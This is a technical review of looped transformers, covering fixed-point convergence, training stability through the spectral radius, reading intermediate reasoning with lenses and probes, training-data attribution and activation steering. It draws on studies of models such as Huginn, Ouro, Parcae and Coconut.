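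The researchers ran each model for 128 passes, took the last state as an approximate fixed point, and measured how far earlier states were from it. This distance must be zero at pass 128 for any model, so the evidence for convergence is how early it becomes small. Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae settled within a few passes. Ouro kept drifting, even though the change from one pass to the next became small. Such changes can still add up to a large distance. If a state moved by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on in the same direction, it would travel 5.4 units in 128 passes, and the total would keep growing without limit.

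The state keeps changing within a pass, because each layer in the loop settles at its own fixed point. Suppose a loop has two layers, B₁(x) = 0.5x + 3 and B₂(x) = x − 2. A full pass computes 0.5x + 1, which has a fixed point at 2. The first layer turns 2 into 4 and the second turns 4 back into 2, so the state alternates between 2 and 4. Blayney and colleagues prove that, in general, once the state at the start of a pass stops changing from one pass to the next, so does the state after every layer. In the three models that settled, the residual stream follows a constant cycle.

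A few of Huginn's tokens never settle to a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues had already seen states that circle (orbits) and others that keep moving in one direction (sliders). Blayney and colleagues searched for both across the whole GSM8K test set and found that only about 0.02% of tokens failed to settle. With a long system prompt describing the assistant's character, the figure rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of problems contained at least one such token. Replacing that prompt with padding of the same length gave 0.05%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The exact figures depend on thresholds the researchers chose by eye, but these tokens remained rare under other settings.

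### Repeated attention and repeated stages

Attention patterns settle along with the states. A layer computes its attention pattern from the current state, using the same query and key weights on every pass. If the state barely changes, the pattern can't change much either. Blayney and colleagues turn this into a bound:

‖change in attention pattern‖ ≤ (Mκ/√m) · ‖change in attention input‖,

where M is the largest size the attention inputs can have, κ measures the size of the combined query and key weights, and m is the number of dimensions in an attention head. This explains why each layer's pattern is so similar from pass to pass. Ouro showed the same regularity over its first eight passes without reaching a fixed point, so settling is sufficient for stable attention over a short run but not necessary.

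Each pass also tends to go through the same stages as an ordinary model does over its full depth. The researchers scored how widely attention spreads at each layer, from 0 if every token attends to a single token to 1 if it attends equally to all available tokens. They correlated the scores along one pass, including any opening and closing layers, with those along an ordinary model. The comparison model was Llama 3.2 1B, except for Parcae, which they compared with a version trained to make only one pass.

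| Model | Receives the input on every pass | Settles | Correlation with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Yes | Yes | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Yes | Yes | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | No | No | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Yes | Yes | −0.24 |

The retrofitted Llama inherited its stages from the model it was built on, so its high score isn't surprising. Parcae is stronger evidence because it was trained as a looped model from the start. Blayney and colleagues also trained small looped models with exactly four passes and rewarded only the final prediction. These models repeated a similar sequence of stages on each pass, although nothing in the training required the earlier passes to resemble an ordinary model.

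Ouro has no closing layers, so its loop has to prepare the output itself. Under the logit lens, next-token predictions improved towards the end of a pass, got worse early in the next pass and then improved again. The early layers apparently convert the state back from a form suited to output. The larger Ouro 2.6B goes through the stages twice per pass. Its developers made it by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller model, and each half still behaves like a complete model.

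Huginn settles, but its attention stages don't resemble those of an ordinary model. This is probably because it rescales its residual stream after every sublayer, which prevents a few entries from growing very large. In many transformers, such large entries help to produce the usual attention stages. When the researchers removed the feedforward output that creates them in the retrofitted Llama, its stages also stopped resembling those of an ordinary model. Huginn's passes are still useful, since linear probes for the answers to multiple-choice science questions became much more accurate over roughly the first ten passes, then levelled off.

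### Feeding the input back in

Three of the four models combine the original input with the current state at the start of every pass, a design known as input injection. Prairie and colleagues write the update of such a model as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e),

where x(t) is the state after t passes and e is the input from the opening layers. The matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over directly, B determines how the input enters, and R contains everything that attention and the feedforward sublayers add. In a model that combines state and input with one learned matrix, A is the half that multiplies the state and B is the half that multiplies the input.

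If we ignore R, the state after n passes is

x(n) = Aⁿ x(0) + (I + A + A² + … + Aⁿ⁻¹) B e.

When the spectral radius of A is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the second approaches (I − A)⁻¹ B e, so the state eventually depends on the input but not on its starting value. With A = 0.5, Be = 3 and a starting state of 0, the state goes 3, 4.5, 5.25 and approaches 6. With A = 1, it grows by 3 on each pass and reaches 384 after 128 passes.

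A model without input injection carries its whole residual stream into the next pass, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is 1. With injection, training can change A, and in wide models the standard Xavier initialisation already gives a spectral radius of about √(2/3), or 0.82.

Blayney and colleagues tested injection in randomly initialised 12-layer loops. Most arrangements of the normalisation steps settled with injection, and none settled without it. One arrangement without injection appeared to settle because its states pointed in almost the same direction on successive passes, but the states were growing without limit, so each new contribution was too small by comparison to turn them. The arrangement used in Ouro failed to settle even with injection, so adding injection to Ouro might not stop its drift.

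In trained models, they measured a spectral radius for A of 0.24 in Huginn, 0.45 in a retrofitted TinyLlama, 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama and 0.52 in a retrofitted OLMo-2. If the linear part acted alone, a radius of 0.52 would leave about 0.1% of the starting state after ten passes. But they caution that this analysis doesn't hold for Huginn or Ouro, because both rescale the residual stream, which the update equation leaves out. Huginn's 0.24 therefore describes only one of its matrices and can't explain why the model settles.

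### Keeping the loop stable during training

Prairie and colleagues traced training failures to the same matrix, A. They trained looped models without normalising the residual stream and recorded the spectral radius of A throughout. The radius stayed below 1 in runs that converged and reached 1 or more in runs where the state grew out of control.

Parcae makes such values impossible. Its A is a diagonal matrix with entries

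exp(−Δ · exp(a)),

where training adjusts a and the step size Δ separately for each entry. Since exp(a) is always positive, the result lies between 0 and 1 for any positive Δ. With Δ = 0.5, the entry is 0.025 when a = 2, 0.61 when a = 0, and 0.997 when a = −5. A diagonal matrix also can't produce the temporary growth in the earlier example, because it multiplies each entry of the state separately. The constraint applies only to A, so R can still mix the entries or amplify them.

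The constraint made training much less sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. An unconstrained model converged only at the lowest of the five rates tested. A model that normalised its residual stream, as Huginn does, converged at the lowest two, and Parcae converged at all five. Parcae also outperformed a plain transformer with the same number of parameters and the same training data. With 1.3 billion parameters and eight passes, it scored 28.44 on a collection of language tasks, compared with 25.45 for the transformer, but it used more computation per token.

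Constraining A was not enough to make every number of passes useful. A 140-million-parameter model with only this change had a loss of 2.97 after eight passes but 8.99 after one. When Prairie and colleagues also drew a separate number of passes for each training text, the loss after one pass fell to 3.38. Extra passes beyond the training average brought almost no improvement. The loss followed

loss(T) = floor + Z · exp(−zT/μ),

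where T is the number of passes, μ is the average used in training, and Z and z are fitted constants. Once the exponential term has nearly vanished, more passes leave the loss where it is.

Blayney and colleagues then tested the effect of the spectral radius directly. They replaced Parcae's A with a single number ρ, trained versions with ρ from 0.25 to 1 using at most 16 passes, and tested them with up to 128. With ρ = 0.25, the size of the state, the prediction error and the attention stages stayed steady beyond pass 16. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, predictions got worse and the stages drifted. Because the versions differed only in ρ, this experiment is better evidence that the spectral radius plays a causal role than a comparison of Ouro with Huginn, which differ in many ways.

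### Dependence on the input

A model could settle and still be useless, for example if it reached the same state for every question. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proves that if a loop receives the input only at the start, then for almost all weights its fixed points are isolated. The input can affect which of these points the loop reaches, but not where they are. The tanh example has this limitation, since every positive starting value leads to 0.96. The final state's sensitivity to small changes in the input also shrinks exponentially with the number of passes, which leaves little signal for training.

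If the model receives the input e on every pass, the fixed point can vary smoothly with it. When the spectral radius of the full Jacobian J is below 1, the sensitivity is

dx*/de = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂e.

For F(x) = 0.5x + 3e, J is 0.5 and ∂F/∂e is 3, so the sensitivity of the fixed point to e is 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. The iteration converges to 6e from any starting state. Huginn's developers started its loop from random noise because they also wanted the result not to depend on the starting state.

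Labovich trained single-layer looped transformers on Sudoku, chess puzzles and running parity. In running parity, the model outputs at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The models ran for up to 30 passes in training and 500 in testing. On parity, they were trained on strings of 32 bits and tested on strings of 512, and every model that received the input only once scored zero on the long strings. Labovich attributes this to the longer string changing the size of the state, and with it the set of fixed points, so that a model can't reuse the choices it learned. On the harder problems in all three tasks, the best model that received the input repeatedly beat the best one that received it only once.

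Stability also depends on where the input enters. In a simplified one-number model, let g be the factor that the mixing step applies to the old state and h the slope of the layer's update. If the mixture of state and input replaces the residual stream, each pass multiplies a small difference in the state by (1 + h)g. If the mixture affects only the update and the old state carries over unchanged, the factor is 1 + hg. With g = 0.3 and a weak update of h = 0.1, the factor is 0.33 in the first design and 1.03 in the second. The second design is stable only if the update counteracts the existing difference. In the Sudoku tests, no model with the second design reached a fixed point without normalisation at the end of each sublayer.

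This normalisation stabilises the loop by shrinking the Jacobian. In one Sudoku model, the spectral radius of a full pass was 0.96, but removing the normalisation from the calculation at the same state raised it to 5.59. The best model with such normalisation scored 13 percentage points higher on hard Sudoku puzzles than the best one without it, and 4.5 points higher on hard chess puzzles.

### Settling on the wrong answer

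Labovich also tested whether each Sudoku model settled on five test puzzles. The results for models with one block show that A alone reveals little and that settling is only loosely related to accuracy. The radius of a full pass is the spectral radius of its Jacobian, averaged over the puzzles on which the model settled.

| Old state carries over unchanged | Outer normalisation | Learning rate | Radius of A | Radius of full pass | Puzzles settled | Hard puzzles solved |
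|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 2 of 5 | 37.1% |
| No | No | 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 5 of 5 | 21.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.001 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 16.2% |
| No | Yes | 0.003 | 3.90 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 2.4% |
| No | No | 0.003 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 4 of 5 | 0.0% |
| Yes | No | 0.001 | 1.13 | none settled | 0 of 5 | 1.6% |

The fifth model has no outer normalisation, so the update equation applies to it. Its A has a radius above 1, yet it settled on four puzzles because R offset the growth. Keeping the radius of A below 1 is therefore a useful design rule, but the full network doesn't need it to settle. The fifth model solved none of the hard puzzles, while the first model solved the most despite settling on only two of its five test puzzles. Five puzzles are too few to estimate how often a model settles, but enough to show that settling doesn't guarantee a correct answer.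 Labovich treats his conditions as necessary but not sufficient for reliable performance over many passes. They also apply only near a fixed point and don't show whether the model will reach that point from its starting state.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent network for puzzles such as Sudoku, is designed on the assumption that its state will reach a fixed point and stay there. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that the trained model violates this assumption, which limits its performance. The model also has several fixed points for a puzzle, some of which correspond to false solutions. At a fixed point, the network's update leaves the state unchanged, but the answer can still be wrong because the update has no access to the correct one. The model usually keeps the first fixed point it reaches, often the one closest to its starting state,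 which the paper calls guessing. Changes based on this analysis improved the model's results considerably.

If a model settles by pass 20, a developer can expect that running it for 40 passes will change little and that a monitor that works on the settled state will keep working. The same can't be assumed of Ouro, whose performance falls when it runs for more passes than in training. But convergence may also limit what a loop can do, because once the state has settled, further passes can't carry out new steps of a calculation. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether this restricts reasoning.

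Eigenvalues also don't identify the algorithm a network has learned. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied two kinds of small looped transformer in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, both trained to follow a chain of relations from one entity to another. In one, the current entity stayed at the answer position while attention moved to the next relation on each pass. In the other, the entity's representation moved along the sequence from one relation to the next. Both worked on chains somewhat longer than those in training but became unreliable on much longer ones. Liang and colleagues distinguished the two mechanisms by decoding intermediate states and swapping them between runs.

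## Reading the intermediate steps of recurrent computation

When a language model reasons in text, anyone can read its partial results, but a looped model may compute similar results inside its passes, where they stay hidden. Suppose such a model computes (2 × 3) + 1. If it multiplies first, some state should represent 6 before any state represents 7, and a suitable readout should show them in that order. Researchers have found little evidence of this order in Huginn, but much more in small models trained on tasks with known steps.

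### Huginn's arithmetic

Lu and colleagues gave Huginn problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to answer without showing any work. They ran 16 passes and read the state after every layer in two ways. The first was the logit lens. The second, which they call the coda lens, sends the state s through Huginn's two closing layers C before applying the output matrix W:

scores = W · norm(C(norm(s))).

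The two lenses disagreed, and which one gave sensible results depended on the layer. These are the five highest-scoring tokens for one problem on the last pass:

| Layer of the core | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The pattern held across 100 problems. At the fourth layer, nearly all of the coda lens's top tokens were digits or minus signs, and almost none of the logit lens's were. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output feeds both the next pass and the closing layers. The closing layers never receive the first layer's output in normal use, so they may be unable to decode it. An analyst who applied only the logit lens to the fourth layer would find almost no trace of the arithmetic.

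To look for steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They applied the logit lens at the third layer and the coda lens at the fourth, where each worked best. If Huginn worked in order, the intermediate result should have risen in the rankings first. Instead, both numbers rose together over the first few passes, and the final result generally ranked higher. In most problems the two switched places at around pass 6. The researchers suggest that the model might have been revising its answer from the intermediate result, but they didn't test this.

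Extra passes also did little for harder problems, and on GSM8K they were a poor substitute for written reasoning. Without written reasoning, Huginn scored 3.11% with 4 passes, 4.93% with 32 and 4.62% with 256. With written reasoning and 64 passes, it scored 24.87% under strict scoring and 38.13% under a more flexible rule.

Lu and colleagues caution that their results don't rule out hidden reasoning, which may be too subtle or too spread out for their tools to detect, and they recommend activation patching as a next step. Huginn may also have had no reliable procedure for a lens to find, since it answered only 19% of the full set of 2,000 one-digit problems correctly.

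### Plans in Sokoban agents

Researchers have had more success with recurrent agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents update a recurrent state several times before each move. Training rewards them for solving levels but gives them no plans to imitate. The state has the same layout as the board, so researchers can probe one square at a time.

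*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) trained linear probes on these states. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed a route several moves long. Adding the probes' vectors to the state to represent a different route changed the agent's moves accordingly. *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) also used linear probes to predict and alter an agent's future moves. The paper found that the agent sometimes paced in circles in difficult positions, which gave it more time to compute before it had to commit.

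These interventions are stronger evidence than the readings from Huginn because they connect the decoded plan to behaviour. The task also suits probes unusually well because the agent eventually makes the moves it has planned, and those moves can serve as labels for training a probe. By contrast, the intermediate result of a sum may never appear in a model's output.

### Following links around a ring

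In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) designed a language-like task in which every correct step is known. The model reads a shuffled list of links that join 16 numbered nodes in a ring, and must name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. With the links 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, the answer for four hops from node 3 is 9, and a model that follows the links has to pass through 11, 6 and 2. The training loss used only the final output, so it never rewarded the model for representing these nodes along the way.

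The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every layer application and every hop. They counted a node as readable when the probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. In a model with four layers run eight times, the nodes on an eight-hop path became readable in order, roughly one per pass. The model needed about two passes for the first hop and later made two hops in one pass.

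The number of hops per pass depended on how many passes the model was trained with. A model with two layers run 16 times made about one hop per pass in two of the three runs examined, and finished by pass 12. A model with eight layers run four times made several hops in a single pass. An analyst therefore can't assume that one pass corresponds to one step of reasoning.

The readings also showed that the 16-pass model took the forward route around a ring of 16 nodes. Twelve hops forward end at the same node as four hops backward, so a model could take the shorter route. Probes found all 12 nodes on the forward path, with peak scores of 0.92 to 0.96, while the three nodes on the backward path never scored above 0.29.

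On this task, looping made the computation easier to read. A plain 32-layer model failed in all five runs at the learning rate that suited the looped model, but solved the task in four of five runs at a lower rate. In one successful run, on a four-hop problem, no node after the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and all the remaining nodes became readable between layers 26 and 30. The looped model spread the same kind of calculation more evenly over its layer applications.

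The logit lens worked much less consistently than the probes. For each of the three looped designs, it followed successive nodes in only one training run. In the other runs it showed only the final answer, although probes found the intermediate nodes in most of them. Sesodia and colleagues point out that Lu and colleagues trained no probes on Huginn, which may explain part of the difference. Probes can also fail, as in one run of the 16-pass model that answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly even though hops 2 to 7 never became readable.

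To test whether the model used these states, the researchers copied the state at the answer position from one problem into another that started at a different node of the same ring. In two of three runs of the eight-pass model, copying after the second pass made the model give the first problem's answer every time. In the third, this took a copy after the sixth pass. But the copied state may have contained more than the current node. If the model used only the current node, copying a state from a different ring should have made it continue from that node along the links in the second problem. Only one of five runs did this more often than chance, in at most 19% of cases against a chance rate of about 6%.

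### Chains of remembered facts

The ring task gives every link in the prompt, but *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied models that must recall the links from their weights. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs to find the intermediate answer, John Lennon, called the bridge, and then Yoko Ono. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 40,000 facts about invented entities and 273,600 two-step combinations. They left 5% of the facts out of all training combinations, so questions that joined those facts tested whether a model could chain facts it had only seen separately.

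The logit lens showed three stages in the training of a model with four layers run twice. At first, the model answered training questions without a readable bridge, which suggests memorisation. Later, the bridge became readable and the correct answer followed at greater depth, but only for facts the model had already seen in other combinations. Much later, the same order appeared for the held-back facts. A plain eight-layer model also produced a readable bridge for those facts but never completed the second step, because training had never used them as a second step and so had not led its later layers to store them.

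A model can also fail to use a bridge that it represents clearly. *DiscoLoop* (2026) studied a looped model in which the logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of almost 1 after the first pass. The same layers could also answer the second question on its own, but the model still made mistakes when the two questions were combined. Replacing the state at the bridge's position with the bridge's ordinary input vector improved the model's performance. The first pass had apparently left the bridge in a form suited to output rather than the input form that the second pass needed.

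The question format helps explain why the bridge was so easy to read in Kohli and colleagues' models. Each question is an entity followed by one or more relations. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the model's computation at the first relation can't depend on whether a second follows. When a question asks for a single fact, the correct output at the first relation is the bridge, so training directly taught the model to produce it there.

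*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) follows a newly trained 30-million-parameter copy of one of these models through chains of up to ten steps. The preprint reports that no intermediate entity met its test for being readable through the output matrix on any pass, but that the answer appeared abruptly. In four-step problems, the correct answer typically scored 0.81 below its strongest competitor one pass before it took the lead, and 6.30 above it one pass later. The answer first took the lead on pass 1 in the typical one-step problem and on pass 4 in the typical ten-step problem.

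If the argument about question format is right, the missing intermediates should still have been readable at earlier tokens, where the model has to answer shorter chains. The model may have moved each result along the sequence, as one of Liang and colleagues' small models did. Someone who looked only at the answer position would then see the answer but none of the intermediate steps. The jump may also look sharper than it is, because Lam-Muir recorded the state only once per pass, and each pass contains four layers.

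This preprint deserves less weight than the other studies because it has a single author and covers one kind of small model, trained twice from the same random seed. Lam-Muir fixed the criteria in advance, which helps, and reports that the results narrowly missed one of them (1.46 against a required 1.5). Lam-Muir also withdraws an earlier claim that the state slowed down when the model reached its answer, because the effect depended on how the state was measured. The study didn't test whether the abrupt change affects later computation.

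Reading predictions after each pass doesn't reliably reveal when a calculation has finished. Kohli and colleagues tried stopping the loop once its predictions barely changed between passes, but this rule often stopped it too early, while the model was still uncertain. Also requiring a confident prediction worked better. Running the loop for too long did harm too, because the correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor grew to a peak and then shrank, for both short and long chains. A reading taken on the last pass may therefore miss when the model was most certain.

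### Hidden states in place of written steps

Another group of models feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a written token. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two methods for training such models, Coconut and CODI. Coconut starts from a model that writes its reasoning and replaces one written step at a time with a hidden state, called a latent token. CODI trains a model to match the hidden states of a version that still writes its reasoning. The paper applies both methods to GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, with six latent tokens per question.

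Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed their six latent tokens. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers without them. Comparable models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47 to 98% of their steps. Earlier work had claimed that Coconut uses latent tokens to search many routes at once on these problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that its advantage over direct answers nearly disappeared when the same model learned to answer both ways from the same data. Without this check, they might have decoded the tokens and explained a computation that made no difference to the answer.

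The models did need some latent tokens on GSM8k-Aug, a set of school mathematics problems. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens decoded from Coconut's latent states included, in order, the two products, 30 and 40, and their sum, 70.

The researchers then searched for such solutions automatically. They took the ten highest-scoring tokens at each latent step and checked whether a complete known solution appeared in a valid order. Steps could also use numbers from the question as inputs. They found a solution for 65 to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24 to 36% of incorrect ones. As a control, they searched for five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one 2 to 8% of the time.

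These figures partly reflect the search's generous rules. When the search couldn't take numbers from the question, the rate for correct answers fell to 8–17% in three of the four models. Those models usually represented the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them. The control is also fairly easy to beat, since a solution to another problem usually involves different numbers.

A second method doesn't need a known solution. It takes the top number at each latent step and looks for a calculation that could have produced it. It then changes one number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes to match that calculation. For example, if Carmen had solved four crosswords instead of three, the decoded 30 should become 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such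 checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for incorrect answers, so failing to find a solution can be a sign that the answer is wrong.

Coconut was harder to read in the larger model, with rates up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2, while CODI's changed by no more than 8 points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also note that both methods learn from written solutions, which may be why their hidden states resemble written steps. A model that learns latent reasoning during general pre-training might not be readable in this way. Their evidence is also correlational, since changing the question can alter many parts of the computation at once, so it doesn't prove that the answer depends on the decoded number.

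### What a readout can miss

Most output layers normalise a state before reading it, so a state h and a state 100h give the same predictions. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, examined how this affects training. If the loss L is the same for every positive multiple of h, its slope in the direction of h must be zero:

∇L · h = 0.

The loss on that pass therefore does not directly limit the state's length. If a loop adds its updates to the old state, the length carries over to the next pass and can keep growing.

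Sharma and Vu trained looped models with four passes and applied a loss after each pass. Their results for 129-million-parameter models show how much the readout affected perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better.

| Readout used in training | Length of final state | Perplexity after 1 pass | Perplexity after 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | 56,051 | 4.98 | 4.97 |
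| Not normalised | 77 | 4.68 | 4.55 |
| Normalised, with a penalty on length | 22 | 4.67 | 4.53 |

As in Blayney and colleagues' untrained loops, when a state grows very long, further updates barely change its direction. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a state of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but a state of length 1,000 by only about 0.3 degrees. Later passes then have little effect on the normalised state, which explains why the first model gained nothing from them. A logit lens would make such a model seem to have finished its calculation after one pass.

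The growth in the state's length seems to contain little useful information in these models. When Sharma and Vu reset the state to its first-pass length after each pass, the loss rose by at most 0.0055. The logit lens therefore misses a large change in the state, but it probably doesn't miss any hidden reasoning. Sharma and Vu removed normalisation between passes for these experiments, so models that keep it, such as Ouro, may avoid the growth altogether. Ouro's normalised output still doesn't depend on the state's length, and multiplying the final state by anything from 0.1 to 10 left the loss essentially unchanged.

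Comparing a model's states with its answers can also mislead. *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) found that extra passes narrowed the gap between the knowledge in a looped model's representations and what the model expressed in words, but partly because the representations lost knowledge. The paper also found that the models' ability to perceive their own representations appeared only on the final pass.

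### Tracing training examples to passes

Researchers can also study a looped model without decoding its states, by asking on which passes a training example influenced its computation. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called step-decomposed influence, which extends TracIn. TracIn compares the weight changes that training on each of two examples would produce. If the changes are in similar directions, training on one example should reduce the loss on the other.

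The gradient for a looped layer's weights is a sum with one term per pass. Suppose a loop multiplies its state by a single weight w, starts from 1 and runs twice. The result is w², and its derivative is 2w, of which w comes from the first use of the weight and w from the second. If w is 3, the total of 6 divides into 3 and 3. The influence of training example z on pass t of test example z′ is

Iₜ(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ gₖ(z) · φₜ,ₖ(z′),

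where k runs over saved versions of the model, ηₖ is the learning rate, gₖ(z) is the gradient for the training example, and φₜ,ₖ(z′) is the part of the test example's gradient that comes from pass t. Adding up Iₜ over all the passes gives the ordinary TracIn score for the looped weights. The breakdown can reveal effects that the total hides. An example with an influence of +4 on an early pass and −4 on a late one has a total of zero, as if it had no effect.

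Storing a full gradient for every pass and example would take too much memory, so the method compresses the gradients as it computes them. In a 135-million-parameter model, the compressed scores had an error of about 4%, and one processor could handle 40 examples at a time instead of 4.

Kaissis and colleagues first used the method on a looped transformer trained to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. On the string 0101…, influence rose and fell every four passes. A model that updated the parity after each digit would show the same rhythm, because the parity on this string repeats as 0, 1, 1, 0. To check for this pattern, the researchers grouped the model's hidden states into four clusters and found that the model moved through them in a nearly fixed cycle. A table that assigned an answer to each cluster was right on every held-out alternating string and on about 93% of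 the 40-digit test strings.

In a 328-million-parameter chat model, nearly all the influence fell on the last few passes, and the final pass alone usually accounted for at least half. This was true whether the model ran for 2 passes or 16, so Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps an internal count of its passes. A simpler possible explanation is that the state settles towards a fixed point and each pass halves small differences. Every later pass would then halve an effect on an earlier pass, so the last pass would contribute about half the total, the one before it a quarter, and so on, for any number of passes and without a counter.

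Harder Sudoku test puzzles showed influence at later passes through the loop than easier ones did, which fits the finding that harder puzzles benefit more from extra passes. The difficulty of the training puzzles mattered much less. On hard test puzzles, 25.3% of the influence of hard training puzzles fell in the second half of the passes, compared with 24.3% for easy training puzzles.

The scores don't show what a state represents. Kaissis and colleagues also warn that the scores measure how similar gradients are, so removing a training example might not change the model's behaviour as expected.

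### When decoding works

The evidence is strongest for matching the readout to the layer, because researchers could change the readout without changing the model. Huginn's fourth layer looked meaningless through one lens and numerical through another. In ring models, probes found intermediate steps where the logit lens showed only the answer. Coconut's latent tokens are easier to read with the output matrix because they come from the final layer, whose states the matrix normally reads. For other layers, a separately trained probe is safer if the analyst has labels for the steps.

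Supervising intermediate states seems to help make them readable, although the Sokoban agents and looped ring models developed readable steps without it. When Sesodia and colleagues applied the training loss at layers 8, 16 and 24 of the plain 32-layer model as well as at the end, intermediate nodes became readable from layer 10 or 16 in the two runs that solved the task. Without the extra loss, they mostly became readable after layer 25. The two set-ups also used different learning rates, so the extra loss may not account for the whole difference.

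The successful studies also used tasks with a short list of possible values at each step, such as 16 nodes, four directions or a few numbers, so an analyst can train a probe on every value and check each result against the correct one. Ordinary text rarely allows this, and none of the successes involved a general-purpose looped model working on open-ended questions. Huginn differs from the small models in its task, its training and the readouts applied to it, so its negative result can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Training probes for each layer and pass of Huginn, on problems it solves reliably, would test whether the readout caused the negative result.

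## Steering a network by changing its internal states

Some of the readings described so far became convincing only after researchers edited a state and saw the output change. Steering uses the same kind of edit to control a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In an ordinary transformer, an engineer usually adds a vector to the state at one layer. A looped transformer runs its layers again on the edited state, so the result also depends on which pass the engineer edits and how the remaining passes transform the edited state.

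### Adding a direction

The engineer first collects pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as a question with a flattering answer and the same question with a frank one. After running the model on both sets, the engineer averages each set's activations at one layer and subtracts:

μ = average(h⁺) − average(h⁻).

This is the same subtraction that gave the quick plural probe. On a new prompt, the engineer adds a multiple of this steering vector at the same layer,

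h′ = h + λμ,

and the later layers process the altered state as usual. A positive λ should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative one should weaken it.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured the effect with multiple-choice questions. They subtracted the score of the answer without the behaviour from the score of the answer with it, and averaged this gap over many questions. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits the average gap as a function of λ. If the average gap is −0.5 at λ = −1, 0.4 at λ = 0 and 1.5 at λ = 1, the slope is 1.0.

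A steering vector can also change things the engineer wanted to leave alone. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, adding the direction of feature 1 raises the reading for feature 1 by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5 each. Large models have more dimensions in which to separate features, but a larger λ still causes more interference. Later layers may also counteract the change, as they do in self-repair. A useful test must therefore check the rest of the output as well as the target behaviour.

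### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against prompting and fine-tuning in two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. Most of the steering methods learned each concept from 144 example texts. The models then answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the whole score 0.

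The benchmark also measured how well each method detected the concept in a text, using AUROC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for random guessing.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means (μ above) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
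| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes detected concepts as well as the difference in means did, but steered less than half as well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it steers. *AxBench* introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. It steered nearly as well as prompting at one layer of the smaller model, but much worse than prompting in the larger one.

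With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, the concept rating rose and then fell with increasing strength. The reported scores already use the best strength for each concept, chosen on half of the instructions and tested on the other half.

Poor labels may explain part of the low score for sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. On several of these sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, although still below prompting. The comparison favours the autoencoders, because *AxBench* sampled from an existing list rather than keeping only the best matches. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that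 these concepts were easier to express. Jørgensen and Hansen regard this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in products.

### Predicting whether a vector will work

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews evidence that a steering vector that works on average may have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. To find out why, Braun tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality.

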